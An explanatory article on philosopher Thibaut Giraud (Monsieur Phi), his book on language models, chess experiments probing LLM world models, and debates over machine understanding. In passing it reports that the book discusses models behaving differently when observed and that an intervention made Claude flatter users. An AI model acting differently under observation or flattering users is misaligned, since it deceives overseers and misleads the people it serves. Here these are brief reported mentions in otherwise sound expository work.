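# Monsieur Phi: Thibaut Giraud's YouTube channel and book on language models and AI risk

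## Who is Monsieur Phi, and how does he explain language models?

Monsieur Phi is a French-language YouTube channel about philosophy. Its host, Thibaut Giraud, trained in logic and metaphysics and now writes and speaks about large language models (LLMs), the best known of which is OpenAI's ChatGPT. LLMs are neural networks that can write because they have learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Giraud's fullest statement on the subject is *La Parole aux machines* (roughly, "The machines have the floor"), a 480-page book published by Grasset in 2025. It opens with the claim that humans have lost their monopoly on language. In *Robots parleurs*, a review for the online journal La Vie des idées, Gautier Anselin (2026) describes the book as an inquiry that follows recent discoveries as they come, in which Giraud takes constant care to teach and criticises commentators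 who have spoken too hastily about AI.

### The papers on logic and ontology

In 2014 Giraud was a doctoral student at the Institut Jean Nicod, a Paris research centre for philosophy and cognitive science, within the École des hautes études en sciences sociales (EHESS). PhilArchive, an open repository of philosophy papers, lists four by him, dated 2011 to 2016, none of them about machines.

Two of the four, *Constructing Formal Semantics from an Ontological Perspective* and its French companion *Sémantique formelle et engagement ontologique*, both from 2014, deal with ontological commitment, or what must exist for a given sentence to be true. By the usual criterion, which comes from the American philosopher W. V. Quine, anyone who takes "There is a table" as literally true accepts the table as a distinct entity, so someone who thinks a table is just atoms in a certain arrangement must treat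 the sentence as loose talk. Giraud prefers to ask what makes the sentence true. If atoms in that arrangement are enough, then "There is a table" is literally true and commits the speaker only to the atoms in that arrangement.

Giraud then applies this to formal languages. Logicians interpret such a language with a "model" (unrelated to language models), which consists of a structure of sets and a denotation function δ that links each term of the language to something in the structure. The formula Pa, "a is P", is true exactly when δ(a) ∈ δ(P). If a denotes a certain tomato and P denotes the set of red things, Pa is true exactly when the tomato is in that set. The metaphysician Edward Zalta regards these structures as a device for proving that a theory is consistent, with no bearing on what the world is like. Giraud treats them as descriptions of how the world makes sentences true. On this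 reading, a philosopher can first decide what exists and then build a semantics to match. Giraud does this for five views, from a strict nominalism on which only individuals exist to a Platonism on which properties exist whether or not anything has them. The ordinary semantics of first-order logic suits the strict nominalist, and Giraud also shows how a nominalist can quantify over properties while being committed only to individuals.

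The earliest paper, *Des objets contradictoires sans contradiction* (2011), is about the round square. If some object is round and square, and nothing round is square, then the object is round and not round, which classical logic forbids. Giraud borrows Zalta's solution, which distinguishes two ways of having a property. A gold bar *exemplifies* being gold, while an abstract object *encodes* the properties that make up its content. Sherlock Holmes, for example, encodes being a detective but exemplifies being abstract. Exemplifying the property of not being round is the same as not exemplifying roundness, but encoding does not follow this rule. The round square can therefore encode both roundness and non-roundness without implying a formula of the form "A and not A". Nor does encoding both make it encode every property. It encodes having a centre and four right angles, but not being red.

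These papers are about how words connect with what they refer to, a problem that language models raise in an unusual form, though it would be a stretch to say the papers anticipate the later book. In Giraud's semantics, the logician supplies the denotation function by hand, but nobody supplies one to a network that learns from text alone. One of the book's questions is whether anything inside the network comes to do a similar job.

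### The channel

Giraud was explaining ChatGPT on YouTube within weeks of its release. *No, ChatGPT isn't smart!*, Bernhard's short commentary for the magazine Le Regard Libre, reports on Giraud's video "What is ChatGPT really capable of?", with guest Lê Nguyên Hoang, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL who runs the channel Science4All. Giraud posted it on 8 January, almost certainly in 2023, since OpenAI had released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. He has also made a video about a GPT model playing chess, and he took part in the argument over a test in which an AI wrote a philosophy paper. The person who graded that paper, speaking on Gilbert's Times of Israel blog, credits him with showing that an AI can frame philosophical problems better than some teachers or students.

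There is little evidence about his audience. The 2020 EA Survey questioned followers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put much of its effort into AI safety. Seventeen respondents said they had first heard of the movement from a YouTube channel, and nine of them cited Science4All and Monsieur Phi, according to *What's going on in video in AI safety these days*, a list on the Effective Altruism Forum. The sample is tiny and the count combines two channels, but it suggests that Giraud's viewers were in contact with the movement at least two years before ChatGPT, so the link predates the chatbot boom. The same list includes Monsieur Phi among the French-language channels with AI safety content.

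### From written rules to learned weights

According to Anselin, the book's explanation of language models begins with a change in how people build AI. In the older, "symbolic" approach, engineers worked out a solution themselves and translated it into formal rules. Every step of the running program corresponded to an instruction that someone could point to. Guigue's lecture slides, *Les LLM ont-ils une conscience?* (2025), date the period of expert systems and logical reasoning from 1960 to 2012, and the period of data and neural networks from 2012 onward.

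In machine learning, engineers build a system that adjusts its own parameters as it works through examples, rather than writing the solution themselves. A symbolic spam filter might contain the rule "delete any message with the words *free money*". A learning filter has no such rule at first and learns from many thousands of messages that people have already sorted. It may end up better at the job, but an engineer who opens it will find numbers instead of a written rule.

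Those numbers belong to an artificial neural network. Its units, or neurons, are small calculations in layers, each layer passing its results to the next. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, and applies a simple function to the total, for instance one that turns every negative total into zero:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)

If the inputs are 1 and 2 and the weights are 0.8 and −0.3, the total is 0.8 − 0.6, so the neuron passes on 0.2. If the second weight changes to −0.5, the total becomes −0.2 and the neuron passes on zero. Learning consists of small changes like this across the whole network, each in the direction that improves performance on the task. Bernhard reports that in the January video, Giraud and Hoang said the model behind ChatGPT has at least 175 billion parameters. That is why nobody can read a trained network line by line like a program.

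### Predicting the next token

An LLM's task is to predict the next token, which may be a word or part of one. The video simplifies this to predicting the next *word*, a harmless simplification that the book corrects. A long or rare word may take several tokens, and each token enters the network as a list of numbers.

Given the unfinished sentence "She opened the umbrella because it was", the network calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. To use invented figures, "raining" might get 0.80, "sunny" 0.08, "late" 0.02, and all other tokens together 0.10. The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. After "raining", a full stop might get 0.55 and "hard" 0.20. The probability of the continuation "raining hard" is then 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16. The software produces a thousand-word essay in the same way, one token at a time.

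The network produces a probability distribution over possible continuations, and the software usually draws from it with some randomness. On these figures, "sunny" would appear about one time in twelve. This randomness is also why the same question can get different answers. Short accounts of LLMs often say that they give the most probable continuation, which is slightly off, and Anselin's own definition is similar.

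During training, the network makes the same calculation on a passage of existing text with the continuation hidden. Engineers then compare its probabilities with the actual next token. This is called self-supervised learning because the text supplies the correct answer, so no person has to label anything. The usual measure of error is −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gave to the correct token. If "raining" was correct and the network gave it a probability of 0.20, the error is 1.61. Adjusting the weights to raise that probability to 0.25 lowers the error to 1.39. Training repeats this over an enormous body of text, which for the model in Giraud's video included all of Wikipedia and millions of other web pages.

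In the example the word that matters most is "umbrella", which stands several places before the gap. Change it to "window" and "raining" becomes a poor guess, while "hot" becomes a good one. To make use of such distant words, today's LLMs rely on a design called the transformer, and in particular on a mechanism called attention. The book presents attention as a way of estimating how much each word in a text matters for predicting the next, however far apart the words stand. The arithmetic underneath is fairly compact. From each token the network computes a query q, a key k and a value v, all of them lists of numbers. It compares the query at the current position with the key at each position j up to and including that one, and turns the results into weights that add up to 1:

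weightⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ/√d)

Here d is the length of the lists. The network then averages the values using these weights. If "umbrella" gets a weight of 0.6, most of what reaches the current position comes from "umbrella". A transformer does this many times in parallel within each layer and repeats it in the next layer, so no single set of weights shows what the model relied on for its answer.

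### From completion to chat, and then to reasoning

Training on raw text produces a completion model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given "What is the capital of Peru?", it may well continue with "What is the capital of Chile?", because lists of quiz questions are common on the web. To turn it into a chat model, developers first train it further on examples of good answers to instructions. Then, typically, people compare pairs of answers, and the developers adjust the weights to favour the kind that people preferred. *Playing chess with large language models* (Carlini, 2023) describes an "instruction-tuned" model as one that developers have aligned to follow human instructions. The model still generates text token by token, but a reply is now more probable than another quiz question.

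Giraud calls LLMs simulators rather than agents. According to Anselin, this means that they respond to inputs without intentions of their own. The term suits a completion model very well, since it will continue a sermon as readily as a recipe. Developers train a chat model to produce one character, the helpful assistant, almost all the time.

Since 2024 developers have added another training stage, which makes "it predicts the next word" a misleading summary of how models are trained, though it still describes how they produce text. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first widely known model trained this way, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method of its own in January 2025. In this stage the model works on problems whose answers a program can check, such as those in mathematics or coding. It writes a long series of intermediate steps before it answers, and the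 training strengthens whatever led to a correct result, whether or not it resembles anything a human wrote. The model predicts each step from the text so far, including its earlier steps, so a longer derivation gives it more text to draw on.

### What the mechanism leaves open

The calculations inside a trained network are so hard to interpret that its makers cannot predict what it will be able to do. According to Anselin, Giraud argues from this that people discover a model's abilities by finding prompts, or text instructions, that produce good results. One such prompt is enough to show that a model can do a task, but showing that it cannot would require ruling out every possible prompt, and the possibilities are practically endless. This is why benchmarks are important, as standard tests that let researchers track progress from one generation of models to the next.

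The asymmetry is real, so a couple of failed attempts don't show that a task is beyond LLMs. But a single success may be luck or a passage remembered from training, and failure on thousands of varied prompts is good evidence of inability, though not proof. A few inabilities also follow from the design. For example, a network that accepts a fixed number of tokens cannot, on its own, use anything that came before them.

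People disagreed from the start about what these facts mean. Bernhard took from the January video that ChatGPT only generates a credible continuation, and concluded that it neither analyses nor synthesises and only appears intelligent. The book accepts this description of the mechanism but rejects that conclusion. Engineers set the network the task of predicting the next token, but we can't tell from that task what the network has to build up internally to do it well.

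Anselin introduces the book with three questions. The first, how LLMs work in practice, is only the starting point. The second is whether they understand what they say. Around page 300, Giraud reaches the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room", a thought experiment against machine understanding, and then compares LLMs with neuroscientific models of consciousness. The third question is whether people can align LLMs, that is, make their behaviour fit their designers' intentions and human interests. Giraud devotes much of the last part of the book to this question, discussing experiments on the inner workings of Anthropic's model Claude and then, from page 367, models that behave differently when they are being observed.

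## What does it show that a GPT model can play chess?

The written record of a chess game lists the moves but not the resulting positions of the pieces, which determine whether the next move is legal. Chess is therefore a good way to test whether a network that predicts text builds some picture of what the text is about. For the chess video, probably from 2024, Giraud interviewed Mathieu Acher, a computer science professor who had run hundreds of games with OpenAI's models. A reader of the blogger Dynomight recommended what is almost certainly this video, describing it as about what chess teaches us philosophically about LLMs. The conclusions attributed to Giraud below come from his book, as reported in Anselin's review.

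### Playing by continuing a record

Chess players record games in a standard format, PGN. A few header lines give the event, the players and their ratings, and the moves follow, written as 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 and so on. To make a completion model play, a program gives it the header and the moves so far, and the model continues the text with the next move. The program adds the opponent's reply and runs the model again. Carlini, who released a bot of this kind in September 2023, put Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen in the header.

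Elo ratings measure playing strength. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5, a player rated R can expect this average score against an opponent rated Rₒ:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rₒ − R)/400))

Two equally rated players each have an expected score of 0.5 per game, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent has an expected score of 0.76. A rating only measures strength relative to other players in the same pool. Ratings on the chess site Lichess, for example, tend to be higher than those of FIDE, the international federation.

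### Acher's games

In September 2023, a widely shared tweet put gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI completion model, at about 1800 Elo. Acher tested this in *Debunking the Chessboard* (2023) by having four OpenAI models play a total of 878 games on a $100 budget. Their opponents were a program that picks legal moves at random and Stockfish, an engine far stronger than any human, which Acher weakened to estimated ratings between 1300 and 2000.

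In 439 games against Stockfish, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct scored 142 points. Acher estimated its rating at 1750 Elo, give or take 50, when the software always took the most probable token, which is the level of a decent club player. The rating fell to about 1520 when the software chose tokens more randomly.

The model also produced an illegal move in 70 of those games, or 16%, but most of these were not chess moves. In 49 games it wrote "1-0", the notation for a win by White. The model was playing Black in 48 of these games, and Stockfish judged its position clearly lost in 44 of them, so the text amounts to a resignation. Other failures were promotions that didn't name the new piece, or the opening bracket of a comment. About 1.4% of games contain a real violation, such as jumping over a piece or moving a pinned one (a piece that shields its own king).

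The chat models did much worse. GPT-4 played at roughly 1300 Elo and made illegal moves in 32% of its games against Stockfish, while gpt-3.5-turbo, the chat version, made illegal moves in 28 of 30 games. Acher concluded that training for chat makes GPT worse at chess. This is plausible, but the comparison can't isolate the cause, because Acher did not know what data OpenAI had used for each model. Willison (2024) reports in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now* that Dynomight got the chat model GPT-4o to play nearly as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct by extensively reworking the prompt. If so, chat models retain some chess skill that the chat format hides.

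### A position that depends on who is playing

Giraud and Acher reportedly went on to discuss how the prompt changes a model's play after 1. e4 e5 2. Bc4 Nc6 3. Qh5. White threatens mate with 4. Qxf7, because only the black king defends the f7 pawn and it cannot capture a queen protected by the bishop. Black can block with 3...g6 or defend the pawn with 3...Qe7. The move 3...Nf6 looks natural because it develops a knight and attacks the queen, but it allows the mate.

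Beginners do play 3...Nf6, so it appears in game records, and a good text predictor should give it a fair probability in a game between beginners and almost none in a game between masters. *Oracle*, by the FIDE Master Yosha Iglesias, gives figures that follow this pattern. Iglesias built the program Oracle to predict human moves by taking the probabilities from gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and correcting them with Stockfish. For a classical game between Carlsen and Kasparov, Oracle gives 3...g6 a probability of 99.5%. For a blitz game between "Jane", rated 608, and "John", rated 602, it gives 3...Nf6 29%. But Oracle's corrections also depend on the ratings, so these numbers overstate the header's effect on GPT alone. Acher found almost no effect from changing the header, but both of the headers Acher used named elite players.

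In *I checkmated chatGPT in 4 moves!*, a post on Lichess, ChatGPT plays 3...Nf6 in this same position. When the queen takes on f7, ChatGPT captures it with the king, which is illegal because the bishop protects the queen. The knight move could be a fair prediction of how a beginner plays, but records of real games don't contain illegal moves, so the king move shows that the model had failed to track the bishop.

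### A queen sacrifice at 98%

Iglesias also tested GPT on a Lichess game in which Black gave up the queen with 24...Qg1+. Given only the record of the game, GPT assigned that move a probability of 98.10%, compared with 1.46% for Nf2+ and 0.44% for Rxe8. Players rarely give up a queen, so the prediction looks like insight.

However, the sacrifice is a textbook pattern. In its usual form, White's rook has to take the queen, which leaves the white king with no free square, and a knight gives mate from f2. The pattern is common in game records and usually follows the same few moves, so even a network with no representation of the board could predict Qg1+ from those moves. The example therefore doesn't show whether the model tracks the pieces or has only learned a common sequence of moves.

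Iglesias interprets GPT's chess play as intuition without calculation, like that of a grandmaster who has to name the next move instantly. The blunder rates fit that interpretation. In bullet games (about a minute per player) between Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura, about 2.5% of the moves they played were blunders, compared with about 5.5% of the moves GPT predicted for them.

### Reading the board inside a small network

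Looking inside the network is a more direct test, but outsiders cannot do that with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) proposed training models on chess to study such questions, because the exact position is always available for comparison. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a chess network small enough to examine in detail.

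Karvonen trained the network to predict the next character in the records of 16 million Lichess games. It had 50 million parameters, started from random weights, and was given no rules or board. After training, 99.8% of its moves were legal, and it scored 64% against the weakest level of Stockfish, roughly 1300 Elo. In a sample of 100 of its games, none still matched a game in the training data by the tenth turn.

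Karvonen then looked for a representation of the board inside the trained network. At each point in a game, every layer produces a list of 512 numbers, A. For each square, Karvonen trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes A as input, to choose between 13 possibilities: empty, or one of six kinds of piece in either colour.

P = softmax(A·W)

W is a table of weights, and softmax turns the totals into probabilities. The probe only adds up weighted numbers, which isn't enough to work out a position from a list of moves, so if it succeeds, the network must have done most of the computation. On 10,000 games that weren't used to train the network or the probes, the best probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly. Probes on an untrained network with random weights reached 74.7%, presumably because many squares are easy to guess, so the evidence that the trained network works out the position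 is the difference between the two figures.

A probe might still pick up information that the network never uses, so Karvonen also intervened. Suppose the network is about to move its pawn from c2 to c3. The probe for c2 supplies a direction p in the 512 numbers that corresponds to "my pawn is here". Karvonen subtracted it from the network's activity x, with α setting the strength:

x′ = x − αp

The game record stayed the same. If the network relies on this representation, it should now play as though the pawn had gone. Karvonen repeated this in 5,000 positions and sampled five moves in each. The intervention raised the share of moves that were legal on the board without the piece from 40.5% to 92.0%. Before it, the network usually moved the missing piece. On the real board, the share of legal moves fell from 99.9% to 85.4%, because the network started moving other pieces onto the "empty"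 square. The edit also unintentionally made the other pawns less distinct.

In the book, Giraud uses an experiment of this kind to challenge the description of LLMs as "stochastic parrots", which recombine learned text by probability without reference to meaning. According to Anselin, he argues that the description leaves out the internal representation behind the probabilities. Whether having such a representation amounts to understanding is a separate question.

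The book's other example comes from Anthropic, whose researchers found patterns of activity in their model Claude that correspond to particular topics or kinds of behaviour. When they changed one pattern, Claude constantly brought up the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they changed another, it flattered the user. This applies the method to a commercial LLM instead of a toy network, and the intervention again shows that the pattern affects the output. But it is weaker evidence than Karvonen's for a world model, meaning a set of representations that tracks the state of a situation. A pattern for a bridge may only mark a topic, whereas Karvonen's probes follow every piece from move to move, and anyone can check them against the true position.

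### Rival explanations

The simplest alternative explanation is memory, but memory of whole games cannot explain legal play in new positions. Iglesias found that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct did just as well on games from after 2021, when its training data ended. Acher started 73 games with ten random moves, and the model kept to the rules in 71 of them. Memory surely helps in the opening. The Spectator looked at games between LLMs from August 2025 and found serious errors after sensible openings, which the models were presumably repeating.

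A patchwork of local rules is harder to rule out. The network might have learned thousands of narrow rules that together give the right position on most boards. One might be that after "Nf3" there is a knight on f3 until a later move shifts it. Probes can't distinguish such a patchwork from a single compact model of the game, because the position could be recovered from the 512 numbers in either case. The illegal moves Acher reported fit the patchwork quite well, since with pins and blocked lines, legality depends on several pieces at once. One of Dynomight's readers mentioned a similar failure in a network trained on expert drivers' routes, which produced strange road connections when roads were closed.

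A patchwork can still track the board, and Karvonen's interventions show that the network's moves depend on what it tracks. In Anselin's summary, though, it is as if the model had extracted a general representation of chess, with its pieces, its rules and a passable strategy. The experiments support the claim about the pieces well, but they don't show that the network has the rules in any general form.

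Karvonen, commenting online as karvonenadam, noted that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on a collection of games by players above 1800 Elo, and guessed that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct had been trained on something similar. That would explain where the skill comes from, but the model could still have a world model, since Karvonen's own network learned to represent the board from chess games alone. The dependence on training data does limit how far the result generalises, because a network that tracks a chessboard after millions of games may do much worse with situations that people seldom write about.

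Another Dynomight reader suspected that OpenAI was secretly passing the moves to a chess engine. The errors make this unlikely, because an engine does not move pinned pieces or stop halfway through a promotion.

### How newer models play

Acher's results are three years old, and the best models now play better. ChessBenchLLM's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* gave these figures in November 2026:

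| Model | Rating | 95% interval | Moves legal at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 99.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 99.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 98.2% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 1643 | 1545–1741 | 99.6% |
| GPT-4 | 6 | −82–95 | 86.9% |

The top three are reasoning models, like OpenAI's o1. Three years after its release, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct is still the strongest of the others on the list. *LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) found the same divide when it tested 44 models against an opponent that moved at random. Reasoning models won 45.4% of their games on average, and the others won 0.7%.

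These ratings are less informative about hidden representations than Acher's games were. ChessBenchLLM gives each model a diagram of the current board along with the moves, so the model doesn't have to work out the position. A high rating mostly reflects how well the model chooses moves.

In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) go further by joining a small language model to a chess network. At first they trained only the connection between the two, starting with questions such as which pieces stand on the g-file. This works rather like a probe that answers in sentences. After further training, the combined system, QUEEN, reached an estimated 2697 on the Lichess blitz scale, close to the median grandmaster's 2730, while the general-purpose Gemini-3.1-Pro reached 2201.

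### What a failed prompt proves

This history fits Giraud's argument that failed prompts cannot prove that a model lacks an ability. Iglesias had seen videos of ChatGPT making illegal moves after a few turns and believed that LLMs could never play a whole game. Prompting a model with a game record instead of a conversation refuted this belief.

Training on the task doesn't remove the problem. *Fine-tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation* reports that further training gpt-3.5-turbo on chess gave much better results when the prompt presented the game as one block of notation than when it split the same moves into chat turns. Results for OpenAI's reasoning model o3 vary just as much from test to test. Kolasani and colleagues rated it at 758 Elo on its low reasoning setting, ChessBenchLLM at 1334, and the organisers of a Kaggle tournament in August 2025, quoted by Chessdom, at 1686.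 The scales and settings differ, so the ratings aren't strictly comparable, but anyone who saw only the first would have badly underestimated the model.

Karvonen's experiments suggest one reason for such swings. The network also represents how strong the players are, since that helps to predict their moves. When Karvonen began games with 20 random moves, the network's score against Stockfish dropped from 69.6% to 16.7%. Adding a "high skill" direction to its activity brought the score back to 43.2%, so a good part of the drop came from the network predicting that weak players would keep playing weakly, rather than from a failure to cope with strange positions.

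In *GPT-5 and GPT-5 Thinking as Other LLMs in Chess*, Acher reports that in August 2025 he got GPT-5 to make an illegal move with a sequence of only four moves. This shows that the model did not follow the rules reliably, even if a better prompt could have improved its play. The older completion model text-davinci-003 made illegal moves in 72 of the 73 games Acher ran with it, and he tried a different header without success. Some untested prompt might have worked, but gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played whole games from the same kind of record, so inability is the more likely explanation for text-davinci-003's failures.

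## Does Giraud think language models understand what they say?

Giraud's opening claim that humans have lost their monopoly on language can be read in two ways. Anselin points out that LLMs already rival us if speaking means producing coherent text in an exchange that feels just like talking to a person, but that this is much less clear if speaking also requires intention, lived experience and a place in social practices. The bookseller's description, Le Grand J's *La parole aux machines*, makes only the more modest claim that we can no longer be certain whether a human wrote the words in front of us. That is hard to dispute, and it is true whatever happens inside the machine.

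On the demanding reading, Anselin's review reports two arguments from Giraud but not a flat yes. He argues that models represent what their text is about and that the best-known argument against machine understanding fails. If both arguments are right, models may well understand something, but neither proves that they do.

### The stochastic parrot

Bender, Gebru and colleagues coined the phrase "stochastic parrot" in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). They treated language as a system of signs, each of which pairs a form, such as a written word, with a meaning. Because a language model's training data contains only forms, they concluded that the model has no access to meaning, however well it learns which forms go together. They discounted high scores on tests of language understanding because researchers had shown that models were exploiting accidental cues in the test questions.

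Bender and colleagues argue that the output seems meaningful because readers supply the meaning. People in conversation share common ground, intend to convey something and keep track of each other's state of mind. They bring the same habits to any text in a language they know, and form a partial picture of whoever wrote it. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-3 produces a fluent biography of the leader of a Russian mercenary group. Readers can easily imagine a well-informed writer behind it, but nobody was trying to tell them anything. The model stitched together linguistic forms from its training data according to how they tend to combine, "without any reference to meaning".

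People often use the phrase more broadly than this. In *Stochastic Parrots*, a 2026 post, Bender denies ever saying that AI is a stochastic parrot. The phrase was one attempt to vividly describe what LLMs do when people use them to produce text.

Giraud replies, as with chess, that the probabilities come from an internal representation. Weather forecasts also consist of probabilities, and good ones come from a model of the atmosphere. Researchers have found such representations in the middle layers of trained networks. Anselin calls them perfectly analogous to those in the brain, where certain neurons fire whenever a person sees or thinks of a particular object.

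Karvonen's chess network contradicts one claim in the 2021 paper. Bender and colleagues wrote that generated text isn't grounded in any model of the world, and couldn't be, because the training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. The chess network's training didn't include that either, yet it learned to track the board from game records. So training on form alone can produce a model of a world, at least one as small as a chessboard. This doesn't refute their point about communicative intent, since tracking the board doesn't require an intent to tell anyone about it.

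### Words without things

Chess is an unusually easy case because its rules and the recorded moves determine everything a game record describes, so a network can work out the position from the moves. Language has no such rules connecting the word "umbrella" to actual umbrellas.

Thierry Poibeau, who studies language processing at the French research agency CNRS, named a book after this gap, *Les mots sans les choses* ("Words without things", 2026). In an advance notice, its publisher, Éditions Rue d'Ulm, describes LLMs as producing coherent and plausible texts without direct anchoring in the world. Poibeau's English-language book, *Understanding Conversational AI*, has a part called "Sense without reference". In philosophers' terms, "the morning star" and "the evening star" differ in sense because they identify Venus in different ways, but they have the same reference, the planet itself.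 The heading suggests that a model could learn how words relate to one another without connecting any of them to the things they refer to.

Others draw stronger conclusions from the same gap. The philosopher Philippe Huneman argues in *About a Pseudo-Knowledge* that LLMs cannot know things, because knowing something requires being able to refer to it. In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argues that words get their connection to things through the senses and movement. He thinks LLMs can pass a text-only Turing test only by drawing on a superhuman quantity of text from people whose words already had that connection.

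The word "direct" matters in the publisher's notice, because most people also know about Napoleon entirely through words, yet they can refer to him. Harnad accepts that people can learn words from other words if they first learned some words through the senses. So the disagreement is about whether a model can acquire the connection between words and the world from the humans who wrote its training text. Experiments on chess can't settle that, because chess moves don't refer to anything outside the game.

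None of this was written against Giraud, and Poibeau is not obviously an opponent. In its later announcement, Éditions Rue d'Ulm complains of both hasty criticism of LLMs and inflated promises.

### The Chinese room

Giraud responds at length to an argument much older than LLMs, which Searle (1980) made in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. Searle had in mind Roger Schank's programs at Yale, which answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, a reader will say no, though the story doesn't include that detail. Schank's programs could do the same because they contained general information about restaurants.

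Searle imagines sitting in a locked room, knowing no Chinese. People outside pass in three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching the symbols by shape and handing others back. Unknown to Searle, they call the batches "a script", "a story" and "questions", and the symbols that come back "answers". The rules are so good that the answers look exactly like a native speaker's. The argument runs as follows:

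1. According to "strong AI", the view that Searle is attacking, running the right program is enough for understanding.
2. Searle, following the rules, is running the program.
3. Searle does not understand a word of Chinese, and no other set of formal rules would change that.
4. So running a program is not enough for understanding.

Searle also answers questions in English. From outside, his English and Chinese answers are equally good, so the answers alone can't show which set comes from understanding. Searle says the difference is that the Chinese symbols have only a syntax, or rules for arranging them, and no semantics, or meaning. He thinks machines can think, since by his account brains are machines, and a device made of other material could understand too if it had the brain's causal powers. But he denies that anything could understand *solely* because it runs the right program.

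Searle's argument applies to LLMs even though engineers train them instead of writing their rules, because a person with enough paper could still do the arithmetic by hand. For the 175-billion-parameter model in Giraud's first ChatGPT video, producing one token takes roughly one multiplication per parameter, or about 5,500 years at one multiplication a second. Nobody has reliable intuitions about a process like that, which is a reason to be careful about applying premise 3 to systems of this size, though it doesn't refute Searle.

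Giraud's answer to the parrot argument doesn't yet answer Searle. Schank's programs already contained a "representation" of restaurants, and the room has one too, in the first batch of symbols. Searle's view is that such symbols represent something only to the people who write and read them, who could just as well treat the contents of a stomach as information. Trained networks make this view somewhat harder to defend, because the moves of Karvonen's network depend on its representation of the board whether or not anyone interprets it. Searle could still say that these are numbers causing other numbers.

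### Who is supposed to understand?

Giraud answers that Searle's argument picks the wrong level of description. In Anselin's account, Searle looks only at the person, who is one part of the system, whereas "it would be relevant to attribute the understanding of Chinese" to the whole room, including the rule book. Similarly, no single neuron in a French speaker's brain understands French.

Philosophers call this the systems reply, and Searle had heard it before the 1980 paper came out. He answers that the person could memorise the rules and all the symbols, do the calculations mentally, and leave the room. The person would then contain the whole system but still have no idea which symbol means "hamburger". If the person doesn't understand Chinese, Searle argues, neither does the system. He adds that the only reason to credit the system with understanding is that it gives the right answers,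 and the example was meant to show that right answers aren't enough.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* collects several responses. Jack Copeland points out that parts of our brains solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, though most catchers couldn't solve them. Something inside the memoriser might likewise understand Chinese. David Cole and Ned Block compare the case to multiple personality. One head contains an English speaker and a Chinese speaker, and we can't learn about the second by asking the first. John Haugeland makes nearly the same point as Giraud. The memoriser merely carries out the program, so whether the memoriser understands is irrelevant to whether a mind that the program creates would.

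In a related version, the "virtual mind" reply, the running program creates a new agent, and this agent is what understands, rather than the person or the whole system. One computer can similarly run several game characters with different abilities. This version fits Giraud's description of LLMs as simulators quite well, because the candidate for understanding would be the assistant that the network simulates rather than the network itself.

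These replies defeat the rejoinder, because even if the memoriser doesn't understand, something the memoriser carries out might. But they only rebut an attempted proof that the system lacks understanding. Searle complained that the systems reply insists, without argument, that the system must understand, and Giraud still needs a positive reason to think it does.

Some philosophers who follow Wittgenstein agree with Giraud that understanding belongs to a whole, but deny that a machine is the right kind of whole. Éloïse Boisseau's chapter *The Metonymical Trap* (2024) takes Maxwell Bennett and Peter Hacker's complaint that neuroscientists credit brains with things only a whole person can do, such as constructing hypotheses, and extends it to machines. Boisseau argues that physical descriptions, such as lifting a beam, apply literally to both people and machines, but cognitive descriptions apply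 literally only to human agents. When two friends split a bill with a calculator, the friends work out the shares. The trap is to treat the instrument as having done the thinking. Anselin uses this argument against the monopoly claim, saying that we project intelligence onto the machine because of its output, when the intelligence lies in what we do with that output.

This is a fair warning about fluent text. It has less force against the chess experiments, where changing a pattern inside the network changes the next move regardless of who is reading. Boisseau could accept this and still hold that "understanding" is the wrong word, since the thesis is about how the word works. Wittgenstein's remark, which the chapter quotes, is slightly less restrictive, since such words can apply to living human beings and to whatever resembles them in behaviour. An LLM resembles them in conversation, though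 in little else.

### Functionalism

Giraud's positive reason comes from functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role. For example, looking out of the window can cause the belief that it is raining, and that belief, together with a wish to stay dry, makes a person pick up an umbrella. For a functionalist, any state that plays this role is that belief, whether in neurons or in silicon. A computer with the same functional organisation as a brain could therefore, in principle, have comparable mental states.

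That claim is about a computer organised like a brain, which an LLM is not. In a model that only reads and writes text, the nearest thing to a belief that it is raining has no connection with wet windows and never leads to anyone picking up an umbrella. So a functionalist can agree with Harnad that words need links to perception and action. Searle considered a robot with a camera and motors, and answered that the camera would only send more meaningless symbols into the room. A functionalist needn't accept this answer, because it again considers whether the person in the room understands and ignores whether the robot does.

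In a well-known objection to functionalism, Block imagines the whole population of China phoning one another in exactly the pattern in which neurons fire in a brain that is in pain. On a functionalist view the nation would be in pain, even if none of its citizens were, which Block finds hard to believe. Cole replies by imagining that each of your neurons is conscious. Each neuron would find it just as hard to believe that together they produced someone who understands English. Neither thought experiment settles the question, though Cole's suggests that the parts of a system are poor judges of whether the whole has a mind.

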